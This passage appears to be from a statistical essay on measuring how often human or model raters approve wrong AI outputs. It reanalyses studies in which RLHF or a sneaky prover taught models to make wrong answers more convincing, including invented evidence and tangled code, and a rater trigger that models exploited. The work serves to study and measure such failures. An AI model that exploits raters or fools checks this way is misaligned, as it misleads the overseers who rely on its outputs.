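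Because the samples were balanced, the prover's accuracy could not have produced these trends directly. The helpful prover solved more problems in later rounds, so the FDR would have fallen in a random sample even if the raters had not changed. Kirchner and colleagues took the same precaution when they tested the verifier, which had to pick the best solution from sets that were half correct and half wrong.

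But the raters' accuracy on a balanced sample doesn't show how many of their mistakes were approvals of wrong outputs. This accuracy equals (*h* + 1 − *f*)/2, which Collot and colleagues call "balanced accuracy" and recommend for choosing raters. It is 70% for the raters in the example, and it would also be 70% for raters who approved 10% of wrong outputs and 50% of correct ones.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary for general readers, reports that people made "nearly twice as many errors" on the solutions most heavily optimized for correctness. Suppose, hypothetically, that raters at first approved 15% of wrong solutions (*f*) and rejected 15% of correct ones (1 − *h*), and that their error rate on the balanced sample then rose from 15% to 30%. They might now approve 45% of wrong solutions and still reject 15% of correct ones,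 or approve the same 15% of wrong solutions and reject 45% of correct ones. Errors would have become easier to miss only in the first case. Since the solutions had become largely unintelligible, many raters may have been guessing, which would make both rates worse.

Even if Kirchner and colleagues had published *f*, it would describe a particular set of wrong solutions. In each round, the study left out about a third of the problems because their 128 attempts were all correct or all wrong, so it omitted every wrong solution to a problem the prover never solved. It also weighted the remaining problems equally, although a model produces more wrong answers to problems it finds hard.

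Suppose a model gets one problem wrong in 10% of attempts and another in 90%, and raters approve 20% of the wrong solutions to the first and 60% of those to the second. A sample with one wrong solution per problem gives an *f* of 40%. Among all the model's wrong solutions, *f* is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 60%, or 56%. To correct the sample's figure, researchers can weight each wrong solution by how often the model gets that problem wrong, which they could estimate from the 128 attempts.

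The results for the sneaky prover come from a separate pilot study with 10 contractors and a limit of one minute per solution. The contractors' accuracy on sneaky solutions fell over the rounds. If every solution was wrong, their accuracy equals 1 − *f*, so *f* rose. But Kirchner and colleagues do not state that they removed correct solutions, and a prover trained to be wrong may still produce some.

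The difference between the contractors' overall error rate and their false-positive rate, *f*, may be small, since the sneaky prover's accuracy fell below 10% during training. Suppose 10% of the solutions shown were correct and contractors judged 62% of all solutions correctly. Treating their accuracy as 1 − *f* would give an *f* of 38%. The true *f* could be anywhere from 31%, if they approved none of the correct solutions, to 42%, if they approved all of them. With that much uncertainty, a modest change in *f* between rounds could go unnoticed, or seem to occur when *f* had not changed.

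The order of the ratings is a bigger problem. The pilot's contractors judged the rounds one after another over about a month, so the apparent effect of training could partly be due to their fatigue. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge this and call the pilot results potentially flawed, but they report the decline in the abstract without this warning.

The pilot also included a version that rewarded the prover only for the verifier's score, as in ordinary training on approval. Contractors' accuracy did not change significantly over three rounds. This is weak evidence against rater exploitation, because an increase in *f* could have been offset by an increase in *h* or by a change in how many solutions were correct.

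A later change to the method would make measurement easier. Kirchner and colleagues found that the helpful prover solved fewer problems than the model trained only on correctness, a loss they call the "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* proposes training one model to solve problems and a second, the "translator", to rewrite the solutions in a form that is easier to check. If the translator keeps every final answer, the original and rewritten solutions have the same accuracy and the same wrong answers. Comparing *f* between them would then isolate the effect of presentation, and even comparing FDRs would be fair.

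### Denominators in reports on model judges

When the rater is a language model, researchers usually call it a judge or a verifier. Gold labels for mathematics and code are often easy to obtain, so studies of such judges tend to be large, but the percentages in these studies have many different denominators.

Gupta and Joshi, citing figures from Cai and colleagues, report that one model judge "produced 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives" on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Both papers define the false-positive rate as *f*, so the 33.6% should mean that the judge approved about a third of the wrong answers, and the 16.2% should mean that *h* was 83.8%.

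Reported figures don't always follow the stated definition, as the survey's 10.3% for a medical rater showed. If the MATH-500 figures were also shares of all verdicts, the judge would have been wrong on 49.8% of outputs, about as often as a coin toss. That makes *f* the more plausible reading, although only the underlying counts could rule out the FDR. At these error rates, the FDR would be 28.6% for a model with 50% accuracy and 9.1% for one with 80%.

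Cai and colleagues use two different denominators for false negatives. They define the false-negative rate as the share of correct answers that the rater rejects. But in a figure caption they describe false negatives as "reaching 38% rates", and they explain in the text that 38% of the answers a rule-based program rejected were correct. That 38% is a false omission rate, because its denominator is the rejected answers. If the program had approved 600 of 1,000 answers, all of them correct, and 38% of the 400 it rejected were correct, it would have rejected 152 of 752 correct answers, a false-negative rate of about 20%.

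*SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, uses yet another denominator, the total number of mistaken verdicts. It reports that "false positives dominate" for its three best judges because 60–65% of their mistakes were approvals of wrong answers. For the raters in the example, 200 of 300 mistakes are approvals of wrong outputs, or 66.7%. If the share of correct outputs rose to 80%, the same raters would approve 80 wrong outputs and reject 160 correct ones, so false positives would make up only 33.3% of their mistakes. *SLMJury* treats its figure as consistent with judges tending to approve by default, but supporting that claim would require comparing *f* with 1 − *h*.

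Even a correctly calculated *f* can mislead if reported alone. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write programs that check whether an AI agent has completed a task. The researchers tested these programs on 1,566 valid solutions and 3,427 invalid ones, 798 of which were deliberate attempts to fool the checks. On one group of tasks, the programs written by GPT-5.6-sol approved 0.0% of these attempts, but they also approved only 23.0% of the valid solutions.

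A program that rejects every solution has an *f* of zero, even though it checks nothing. Such programs were common, and in the records that Yin and colleagues analysed, they caused 87.9–96.0% of the rejections of valid solutions. The main score in *VerifierBench* therefore adds the percentage of valid solutions approved to the percentage of invalid solutions rejected, then subtracts 100. If a program always returns a verdict, this score equals *h* − *f* in percentage points, and a program that gives every solution the same verdict scores zero.

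Results for two of the models show how much *h* matters. Across all tasks, the programs by GPT-6-astra approved 7.4% of the deliberate attempts and 67.4% of the valid solutions, while those by Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro approved 6.8% and 27.4%. If half of the solutions were valid and half were such attempts, the FDR would be about 10% for GPT-6-astra and 20% for Doubao, even though Doubao's programs approved a slightly smaller share of the attempts.

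The mix of solutions in *VerifierBench* is artificial, so the FDR in the pooled test cases would not describe any real agent. Researchers also constructed the wrong solutions, and *f* on those may differ from *f* on a model's own errors. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge with a false-positive rate of only 2.0%, but the wrong answers it judged were synthetic corruptions, so its rate on a model's own errors may differ too. The judge rejected 39.2% of the correct answers.

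### How many wrong outputs a study needs

The precision of *f* depends on the number of wrong outputs, which can be tiny even in a study of reasonable size. A random sample of 250 outputs from a checkpoint with 98% accuracy contains about 5 wrong ones. If raters approve 2 of these, the estimate of *f* is 40%, but the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 12% to 77%. This interval contains the values of *f* that the data don't clearly contradict, and it works better for small samples than adding and subtracting two standard errors. For an observed share *p* among *n* wrong outputs, with *z* = 1.96, its limits are

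[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*·√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Finding no approved errors would not be very reassuring either. With 0 approvals among 5 wrong outputs, the interval still reaches 43%.

The FDR from the same 250 outputs looks far more precise. If raters also approve 196 of the 245 correct outputs, the FDR is 2/198, or 1.0%, with an interval from about 0.3% to 3.6%. But at this accuracy the FDR is a poor measure of how well raters spot errors.

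To estimate an *f* of about 40% to within 10 percentage points, researchers need about 92 wrong outputs. That requires a random sample of about 184 outputs at 50% accuracy, or 4,600 at 98%. Detecting a rise in *f* from 40% to 60% with 80% probability takes about 95 wrong outputs at each checkpoint. Researchers can spare raters most of this work by showing them only wrong outputs, or equal numbers of wrong and correct ones. They still need gold labels to find the wrong outputs among thousands of correct ones.

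These calculations assume independent verdicts, but repeated ratings by one person are not independent. Lenient raters approve more wrong outputs than strict ones, so the hundredth rating from the same person adds less information than the first rating from someone new. If each rater judges *m* wrong outputs and the correlation between two verdicts by the same rater is *r*, the variance of the estimate is about 1 + (*m* − 1)·*r* times what it would be with independent verdicts.

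In the study by Kirchner and colleagues, roughly 8,000 of the ratings concerned wrong solutions, or about 107 per contractor. If ratings by the same contractor had a correlation of only 0.05 (an invented figure), these 8,000 would give about as much precision as 1,300 independent ratings. The correlation affects comparisons between checkpoints less, because every contractor judged solutions from each checkpoint. A lenient contractor raises *f* at all the checkpoints, so much of the effect cancels out when they are compared.

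Several answers to the same question are also related. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a checking program's failures on eight answers to one question, which by the same formula makes the eight answers worth about 1.7 independent ones. Adding judges may help less than expected, since Gupta and Joshi also cite a finding that nine leading model judges made such similar mistakes that they amounted to about two independent votes. Researchers who calculate an interval by resampling their data should therefore resample whole raters or whole questions instead of single verdicts.

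## The study of Wen and colleagues, read with both rates

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, published by Wen and colleagues at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, is the main human evidence that training on approval makes people accept more wrong answers. Wen and colleagues report the false-positive rate, *f*, and the evaluation error rate, *e*, before and after training, but not the false-discovery rate (FDR). Simple arithmetic recovers some of the missing information and puts limits on the rest.

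### Tasks, rewards and raters

For question answering, Wen and colleagues used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). They cut the four answer choices to two, the correct answer and the most popular wrong one, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. For programming, they used APPS, a set of algorithmic problems, and the model had to write a program that passed every test.

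The earlier checkpoint in each task was a small open model that had learned to imitate example answers. Wen and colleagues then trained it on a stand-in for human approval, in three separate set-ups:

- In the "task-specific" set-up, a reward model had learned from human verdicts on answers and arguments of this kind.
- In the "general" set-up, the reward model had learned from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare two models' answers and choose the better one.
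- In the programming set-up, a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This rule agreed with the raters' later verdicts almost as well as raters agreed with one another (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

Thirty-five freelancers rated the answers. They could see the passage and had three minutes per answer. Ten students rated the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own test inputs. Each task had 250 questions. No rater saw the same question twice or knew which checkpoint had produced an output. A rater approved an output by reporting more than 50% confidence that it was correct.

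Wen and colleagues hired 45 freelancers and 20 students, then dropped some after a trial round, including freelancers who blindly agreed with the model. Unselected raters would probably have had a higher *f* at both checkpoints. The pay also discouraged students from admitting doubt, since they earned $2 for answering "unsure" and at least $2 for a verdict at 75% confidence. Wen and colleagues therefore warn against treating the confidence levels as probabilities.

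### What changed after training

Both published rates rose in all three set-ups.

| Set-up | *f* before | *f* after | *e* before | *e* after | Change in approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% | +6.0 points |
| Questions, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% | +14.3 points |

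The "18.3%" for programming, like the "24.1%" in the paper's abstract, is a rise in percentage points. The rate of approving wrong code rose from 29.6% to 47.9%, a relative increase of 62%. Gizmodo reported that people were "24 percent more likely" to approve a wrong answer after the training, and 18 percent more likely to approve wrong code. An 18% relative increase from 29.6% would give a rate of only about 35%.

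An error rate of 58.5% is worse than the 50% a rater would expect from tossing a coin. The raters were still trying, since they used the full three minutes for both checkpoints' answers, and the students spent slightly longer on the later checkpoint's programs (558 seconds against 540). The error rate rose for 71% of raters in the task-specific set-up, 76% in the general one and 90% in programming, so the result was not produced by a few gullible people. Wen and colleagues tested these changes in *e* rater by rater, which is the right unit, and obtained p-values of 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049. There is no matching test for *f*.

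The raters' comments suggest why they accepted the later checkpoints' errors. The earlier checkpoint's arguments sometimes switched from one answer to the other, while the later one's were consistent and contained more plausible invented evidence. The later checkpoint's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters relied on their own tests, which those programs often passed. In one example, the later checkpoint's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier checkpoint's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but raters easily found its mistake.

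To test whether the flawed reward was responsible, Wen and colleagues trained further checkpoints on the gold labels and had people rate them on 160 of the 250 questions. Accuracy improved, and *f* rose much less than after training on approval. This is good evidence that the reward made the difference, but it is weaker for question answering because the gold-label reward ignored the quality of the argument. The explanations were often unconvincing, and many raters answered "unsure", which counts as a rejection and therefore keeps *f* low.

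### A definition with two readings

Wen and colleagues define the false-positive rate in words and then in symbols, and the two definitions do not quite match. In words, it is how often people consider an output correct when it is wrong, which is *f*. The symbols in brackets describe a joint event, that the output is wrong and the verdict is positive. The natural percentage for that event is the share of all outputs that are both wrong and approved.

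The bracketed formula also uses the training reward where it should use the human verdict, as does the formula for the error rate. Taken literally, both would measure how often the reward was wrong. This must be a slip, since Wen and colleagues state that their main results use only the verdicts of real people.

The published false-positive rate can't be a share of all outputs. Approving a wrong output is one of the two ways a rater can be mistaken, so the share of all outputs that are both wrong and approved can never exceed the raters' error rate, *e*. After training, the published rate exceeds *e* in every set-up (65.1% against 58.5%, 70.2% against 48.2%, and 47.9% against 45.7%).

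Wen and colleagues calculated *f* only on questions that both checkpoints got wrong, to make the comparison fair. Every output in that subset is wrong, so the joint and conditional probabilities are equal, and the loose formula gives the correct rate.

For QuALITY, this condition fixes the wrong answer as well as the question. Each question has only two options, so two checkpoints that are both wrong must have chosen the same answer, and only their arguments for it can differ. The programming comparison is looser because two wrong programs can contain quite different bugs.

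The condition also makes the starting model's *f* depend on which trained model it is compared with. Wen and colleagues describe a single starting model for question answering, but its *f* is 41.0% in one set-up and 46.7% in the other. Each figure covers only the questions that both the starting model and that set-up's trained model got wrong. Chance could also explain the gap, because each figure is based on only about 100 questions.

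### Why the raw sample would give a misleading FDR

Wen and colleagues drew the 250 questions in two steps. First they took 200 questions on which both checkpoints were right or both were wrong, keeping the two kinds balanced. Then they added 50 on which one checkpoint was right and the other wrong.

The two checkpoints' accuracies in this sample must average about 50%, whatever their true accuracies are. Each checkpoint is right on about 100 of the first 200 questions, and exactly one of them is right on each of the other 50. An FDR calculated from the raw counts would therefore apply to a model that is right about half the time.

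That would do little harm for QuALITY, where accuracy really was near 50%, but it would for programming. In a critique of the study, *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?* (2025), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll measured an accuracy of 35% for the starting programming model and described this as similar to the original figure. If raters approve 47.9% of wrong programs and we assume they approve 65% of correct ones, the FDR is 42% at 50% accuracy and 58% at 35% accuracy. The raw sample would therefore give an FDR below 50% even though most approved programs were wrong.

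Wen and colleagues avoided this error in the figures they published. They reweighted accuracy, approval and the error rate to undo the effect of the sampling. The false-positive rate needed no reweighting, because all the questions that both checkpoints got wrong belong to the same sampling group and would carry the same weight.

The reweighted figures are less certain than you would expect from a sample of 250. If the checkpoints disagreed on 40% of all questions (an invented figure), the 50 sampled questions on which they disagreed would be 20% of the sample but carry 40% of the weight.

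If each output received one verdict, about 100 questions at each checkpoint give *f* a standard error of roughly 5 percentage points. The rise from 46.7% to 70.2% is then 23.5 points, with a standard error of about 7. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the rise, but its true size could easily be 10 points or 35.

### Where the extra approvals came from

The figures from here to the critique are arithmetic on the published results, and Wen and colleagues do not report them. The recovery formula, which gives the wrong-and-approved share as (*e* + *q* − *a*)/2, works for changes as well as for levels. The opening figure of the paper gives all three changes for the general reward. Approval (*q*) rose by 9.4 points, accuracy (*a*) fell by 1.8 and the error rate rose by 7.4, as Wen and colleagues show there. The change in the wrong-and-approved share is

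(7.4 + 9.4 + 1.8)/2 = 9.3 percentage points of all outputs

The share of outputs that raters approved rose by 9.4 points. Wrong answers accounted for 9.3 of those points and correct answers for only 0.1.

For the other two set-ups, the text gives figures for the changes in approval and error rate but reports only that training barely increased accuracy. The table treats that increase as zero. Each point of actual improvement in accuracy would move half a point from the first column to the second.

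| Set-up | Change in wrong and approved | Change in correct and approved |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | +9.3 points | +0.1 points |
| Questions, task-specific reward | +10.8 points | −4.8 points |
| Programming | +14.4 points | −0.1 points |

The programming result looks like the result with the general reward, in that almost all the new approvals went to wrong programs. With the task-specific reward, raters also approved fewer correct answers than before. On this calculation, only 10.8 points of the 15.6-point rise in the error rate *e*, from 42.9% to 58.5%, come from more wrong answers getting past the raters. The extra rejections of correct answers account for the rest, nearly a third of the rise.

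### Limits on the missing FDR

These changes alone can't give an FDR, which requires the level of approval and not just its rise. But dividing the recovery formula by *q* shows how much depends on that level:

FDR = 1/2 + (*e* − *a*)/(2*q*)

Whatever the approval rate, more than half of the approved outputs are wrong if the error rate is higher than the accuracy, and fewer than half if it is lower.

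Chandna and colleagues put the original accuracy with the general reward at about 52% before training and about 50% after it. Given these figures and the published error rates, only the approval rate is unknown. The table uses three starting values for the approval rate. For the later checkpoint, it adds the reported 9.4 points to each value and sets the fall in accuracy at 1.8 points.

| Assumed approval before training | FDR before | FDR after | *f* on all wrong answers, before | *f* on all wrong answers, after |
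|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 37.6% | 48.2% | 35.2% | 52.6% |
| 55% | 39.8% | 48.4% | 45.6% | 62.7% |
| 65% | 41.4% | 48.7% | 56.0% | 72.7% |

The FDR after training is about 48% in every row because *e* and *a* are then almost equal, so the unknown approval rate hardly affects it. The FDR before training is less certain, but about 40% is a fair guess.

The FDR rose from 40% to 48%, while *f* rose by more than 20 points. The FDR rose less because it had little room to rise before reaching the level of guesswork. At 50% accuracy, raters who approved answers by tossing a coin would have an FDR of 50%, so an approval after training was almost no evidence that an answer was correct. Accuracy barely changed, so it explains little about why the increase in FDR was small.

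The last two columns suggest that the published *f* does not apply to all wrong answers. The rise in those columns is about 17 points in each row, compared with the published 23.5. Raters may have been less easily convinced when only the later checkpoint was wrong, and only the wider figure includes those answers. The difference is also small enough to be sampling error, particularly as 50 questions represent all the disagreements. The published 70.2% covers only some of this model's wrong answers, so it does not show how often people approved its errors in general.

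For programming, the raters' error rate after training (45.7%) was well above the model's accuracy of about 35%, so more than half of the approved programs were wrong. If accuracy stayed at 35% and the published false-positive rate of 29.6% applied to all wrong programs before training, the FDR rose from about 46% to about 60%. The tasks therefore rank differently on the two rates. After training, raters approved a smaller share of wrong programs than of wrong answers (47.9% against 70.2%), but an approved program was more likely to be wrong than an approved answer because the programming model made more errors.

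### Stories cut short

Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people, but they argue that the training in this study was too unusual to show how much that happens in a standard set-up.

They inspected the study's code and found that the question-answering model received only the first 482 tokens of each story. They then used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to answer the question, and it judged that about 86–88% did not. A model that can't tell which of two answers is right will pick the right one about half the time, as both checkpoints did.

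The reward models had even less information, because they received the question, the two answers and the model's argument but none of the story. Without the story, a reward model can reward an argument for sounding good, but it can reward correctness only by accident. When Chandna and colleagues reran the general set-up, reward rose and accuracy fell slightly, as in the original. Their trained models chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

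The programming set-up had milder versions of these problems. It cut off the ends of about a third of the problem descriptions because they were too long, and it limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the token limit encouraged dense code that people find hard to read, but they did not retrain the programming model to test this.

Wen and colleagues ran a repaired version of the general set-up. They gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the model reason before it answered. The reward and accuracy then both rose during training, with accuracy going from 49% to about 72%.

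When Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and prompts but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, yet the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. This result contradicts their summary, where they attribute that pattern entirely to the missing story text. The full stories clearly produced the gain in accuracy, but the fall in accuracy may have disappeared because of the new model or the new prompts, which they did not test separately.

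According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen and colleagues answered that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design, because realistic human evaluation involves cut-off texts and limited information. Wen added that judges in earlier debate experiments could not read the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other sources of information, and that the original paper never mentions the design choice.

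The reply is partly convincing. Nobody can study 5,000 tokens carefully in three minutes, so a reward based on hurried human verdicts would also contain little information about correctness. But the reward model was a poorer judge than the raters it stood in for, because they had the passage and could search it for a quotation, while the model could not.

The critique does not affect the measurements of *f*. People did approve more of the later checkpoint's wrong answers, and the control trained on gold labels is still evidence that the reward was the cause. But the critique raises doubt about how far the result applies to training in which the reward model can check an answer against its source, because the 24-point rise followed training on a reward that could barely detect errors.

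### The repaired model has no known *f* or FDR

Chandna and colleagues ran no human study. They checked whether reward still rose while accuracy fell, and found that it no longer did. They argue that fooling the reward model is an important precondition for fooling people. But an accuracy of 72% is not enough to determine what happened to *f*.

Suppose people rated the repaired model and approved 65% of correct answers both before and after training. Accuracy rises from 50% to 72%. These figures are equally compatible with three invented outcomes for *f*.

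| Change in *f* | FDR before | FDR after |
|---|---|---|
| Falls from 46.7% to 30% | 41.8% | 15.2% |
| Stays at 46.7% | 41.8% | 21.8% |
| Rises from 46.7% to 70.2% | 41.8% | 29.6% |

In the last row, raters are exploited just as much as in the original study, yet the FDR still falls by 12 points. Anyone who compared only the FDRs would conclude that the repair had solved the problem, whichever row was correct.

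There is reason to expect *f* to rise less with the repaired training than with the original, because a reward model that can read the story can penalise invented quotations, which helped convince raters. But the errors that survive such training will tend to be those the reward model misses, and people may miss them too. No later study seems to have repeated the human ratings with either the original or the repaired training. *Position*, which Fluri has since co-written with Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), argues more generally that many studies of humanlike misalignment in models need stronger evidence before they can support critical safety decisions.

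A replication with a more accurate model would have to be larger than the original, because the model would make fewer errors for raters to judge. Detecting a rise in *f* from 40% to 60% would take about 95 wrong outputs. At 72% accuracy, a random sample would need about 340 questions to contain that many. It would need more if the comparison used only the questions that both checkpoints got wrong.

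## Which rate answers which question

A developer who wants to know whether training taught a model to exploit its raters needs the false-positive rate, *f*. Someone about to rely on an approved answer needs the false-discovery rate (FDR). A company that wants to know how many errors it passes on to customers needs the wrong-and-approved share. Each of these choices rests on a premise worth disputing.

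### Detecting exploitation

The argument for *f* runs as follows:

1. Exploitation makes raters approve more of a model's comparable wrong outputs.
2. A measure of exploitation should therefore rise when raters approve a larger share of comparable errors, and stay the same when the model only makes more or fewer of them.
3. Of the three rates, only *f* does both.

Premise 1 is the definition. The reason for premise 2 is that a developer who finds many approved errors has to decide whether to work on the model's accuracy or on the reward, and a measure that mixes the two doesn't help with that decision. This is a reply to the possible objection that exploitation matters because of the harm it does, and that a measure that ignores the number of errors ignores most of that harm. Premise 3 depends on the word "comparable", because if the easy mistakes disappear first, *f* rises even though no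 single error has become more convincing.

*f* can also rise because raters have become readier to approve everything, right or wrong. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, compared two Llama models on mathematics problems, using 19 reward models as raters. With a fixed passing score, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often than the smaller model's for 16 of the 19 raters. Iyengar then set the passing score separately for each model, so that 90% of its correct answers passed. The larger model's wrong answers then passed more often for only 9 of the 19, about what chance would produce, so the earlier difference arose because the larger model's answers scored higher in general, whether right or wrong.

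If training on approval had caused such a shift between two checkpoints, it would still count as exploitation, because raters would be approving more wrong answers. But a stricter passing score would easily undo the shift. Developers can recognise this case only if they measure the true-approval rate, *h*, as well as *f*.

### Relying on approved outputs

People who use a model's work often see only the outputs that raters approved. The errors that raters caught don't harm them, so they need to know how likely an approved output is to be wrong, which is the FDR.

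The FDR also determines whether using approved outputs is worthwhile. Suppose a correct output brings a gain of 1 and a wrong one a loss of *c*. Using approved outputs pays if (1 − FDR) is greater than *c*·FDR, or

FDR < 1/(1 + *c*)

If an error does four times as much harm as a correct output does good, the FDR limit is 20%. Raters with *f* = 40% and *h* = 80% meet this limit for a model with 80% accuracy (FDR 11.1%) but not for one with 50% accuracy (33.3%). Their *f* is the same in both cases, so *f* alone can't determine whether they meet the limit.

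A high *f* may be harmless when errors are rare. If a model is right 99% of the time and raters approve 60% of its errors and 80% of its correct outputs, the FDR is about 0.8%. Using the approved outputs would have a net benefit even if each error did a hundred times as much harm as a correct output does good.

The published FDR may not apply to a user's own questions. If those questions are harder and the model gets only half of them right, the same *f* and *h* give an FDR of 43%. Such users need *f* and *h* to calculate their own FDR.

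The FDR also leaves out correct outputs that raters reject. Iyengar examined an AI agent that repairs bugs in SWE-bench Verified, with a language model rating each repair. When the agent had one attempt per bug, discarding repairs that scored below 0.5 lowered the share of bugs it fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how much damage a bad repair does.

### Counting the errors that get through

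When harm adds up over many outputs, the total number of approved errors matters. This total is the number of outputs times the share that are both wrong and approved. *Give Up to Get More* (2026), a paper on dividing a fixed budget of attempts among questions, reports a similar share in its "falsely accepted" column, which gives the share of all inputs that ended with a wrong answer.

Raters can have a lower FDR than others and still approve more wrong outputs. Suppose strict raters approve 200 of 1,000 outputs, 10 of them wrong, while lenient raters approve 800 of the same outputs, 16 of them wrong. The lenient raters have the lower FDR (2% against 5%) but approve six more wrong outputs. In software where an attacker needs only one flaw, those six could matter more than the lower FDR.

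However, raters who approve nothing get the best possible wrong-and-approved share, zero, so comparing raters also requires the number of correct outputs they approve. The lenient raters approve 6 more wrong outputs than the strict ones, but also 594 more correct outputs (784 versus 190). They are the better choice unless approving one wrong output does more harm than approving 99 correct outputs does good (594 / 6 = 99).

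### Approval as a reward

Suppose a model answers a prompt correctly with probability *p*, and earns a reward of 1 if the rater approves and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is then the approval rate for that prompt:

*p*·*h* + (1 − *p*)·*f* = *f* + (*h* − *f*)·*p*

Gupta and Joshi note that common training methods subtract the average reward of a group of answers to the same prompt, which removes the constant *f*. If *f* and *h* are fixed, the model can earn more reward only by being right more often. Each percentage point increase in *p* adds *h* − *f* points of reward, or 0.4 points for raters with *f* = 40% and *h* = 80%.

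If training can also change how raters respond to the model's answers, there are two more ways to earn reward. For small changes,

change in reward ≈ (*h* − *f*)·Δ*p* + (1 − *p*)·Δ*f* + *p*·Δ*h*

The last term covers clearer presentation of correct answers, which is mostly welcome. The middle term is the incentive to exploit raters by making wrong answers more convincing. At *p* = 50%, raising *f* by one point adds 0.5 points of reward, while raising accuracy by one point adds only 0.4. For these raters, a point of accuracy adds more reward than a point of *f* only when *p* is above 60%. On prompts that the model almost never solves, nearly all of an increase in *f* becomes reward.

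Exploitation also weakens the incentive to be correct. Once *f* has risen to 60%, an extra point of *p* adds 0.2 points instead of 0.4. But the formula doesn't show whether *p* or *f* is easier to raise. A model with no means of finding the right answer can't raise *p*, however large the reward.

The FDR appears nowhere in this derivation. Raters who approve 10% of wrong answers and 20% of correct ones have the same FDR as raters who approve 40% and 80%, but their *h* − *f* is only 10 points instead of 40, so the reward for being correct is a quarter as large. (Some methods also divide by the spread of rewards within the group. At *p* = 50%, that narrows the difference to just under threefold.)

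Experiments support the distinction between a fixed *f* and one the model can raise. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that random mistakes by raters mostly slow learning, while mistakes that a model can learn to trigger may stop or reverse it. In one experiment they describe, Egashira and colleagues used a rater that approved any answer containing the word "python", even if the answer was wrong. Training reduced the share of correct answers to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound rater. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it.

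Researchers disagree about how to choose a rater for training. Plesner and colleagues advise putting precision first, which means a low FDR. Rad and colleagues, as Gupta and Joshi report, advise maximizing *h* − *f*. The derivation supports maximizing *h* − *f* as long as *f* and *h* stay fixed. But Rad and colleagues' own experiments on code suggest that the type of mistake also matters. With *h* − *f* held at 30 points, training ended at a score of 14.6 when most of the rater's mistakes were false approvals and 16.0 when most were false rejections, compared with 20.8 when the rater made no mistakes. Choosing raters by *h* − *f* and breaking ties in favour of a low *f* would be consistent with both the derivation and the experiments.

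### Drawing answers until raters approve one

Developers can also have a model answer the same question repeatedly and submit the first answer that a rater approves. Each attempt ends in one of three ways: a correct approval, with probability *p*·*h*; a wrong approval, with probability (1 − *p*)·*f*; or a rejection, after which the model tries again with the same chances as before. The chance that the first approved answer is wrong is therefore the FDR for that one question, with *p* in place of the model's accuracy, and the number of attempts does not affect it. With *f* = 10% and *h* = 100%, it takes these values:

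| Chance of a correct answer per attempt | Chance that the first approved answer is wrong |
|---|---|
| 10% | 47% |
| 30% | 19% |
| 50% | 9% |
| 70% | 4% |

More attempts only make it more likely that the rater approves something. If *q* is the chance of approval on one attempt, Iyengar's formula for submitting a correct answer within *N* attempts is

(1 − FDR)·[1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*]

In the first row of the table, five attempts give a correct answer 34% of the time, a wrong one 31% of the time and none 35% of the time. Unlimited attempts give a correct answer 53% of the time and a wrong one 47% of the time. *Odds Law* (2026) explains the 53% ceiling with the odds form of the FDR. Since *h*/*f* is ten here, approval multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by ten, from 1:9 to 10:9.

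Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this ceiling on short programming tasks with the models of the time. The raters were the tests that came with the HumanEval and MBPP benchmarks, and the gold labels came from much larger sets of tests. Programs that passed the benchmarks' own tests were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. For some weak models, even the programs that passed were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts, so no number of attempts could have raised those models to GPT-4o's first-attempt accuracy.

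Stroebl and colleagues also found that the share of wrong programs among those that passed rose with the number of attempts. The FDR is fixed only for a single question. In a mixed set, the model soon gets approval on the easy questions, so later attempts go mostly to the hard ones, where a larger share of approved programs are wrong. The paper uses a simple approximation for Llama 3.1 8B, in which 58% of tasks are easy (*p* = 87%) and 42% are hard (*p* = 13%), with *f* = 25% and *h* = 100%. With these figures, about 16% of the programs approved on the first attempt are wrong, rising to 42% on the second and 58% on the third.

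By the third attempt, an approved program is more likely to be wrong than right, so submitting it is worthwhile only if an error does less harm than a correct program does good. In the experiments, when an error did four times as much harm as a correct program did good, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four models tested.

Stroebl and colleagues use "false positive rate" to mean the share of passing programs that are wrong, and they report a higher rate for weaker models. Iyengar later used their released data to calculate *f*, the share of wrong programs that pass. On HumanEval, *f* rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Iyengar presents this as a replication, although the trend is the opposite of the one Stroebl and colleagues reported.

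The two trends are compatible because the two rates have different denominators. If the weak model were right 10% of the time and the strong one 85% of the time (invented figures), and the tests passed every correct program, the FDR would be 12% for the weak model and 5% for the strong one. A stronger model's wrong programs pass the tests more often, but it writes so few of them that its approved programs are safer to use.

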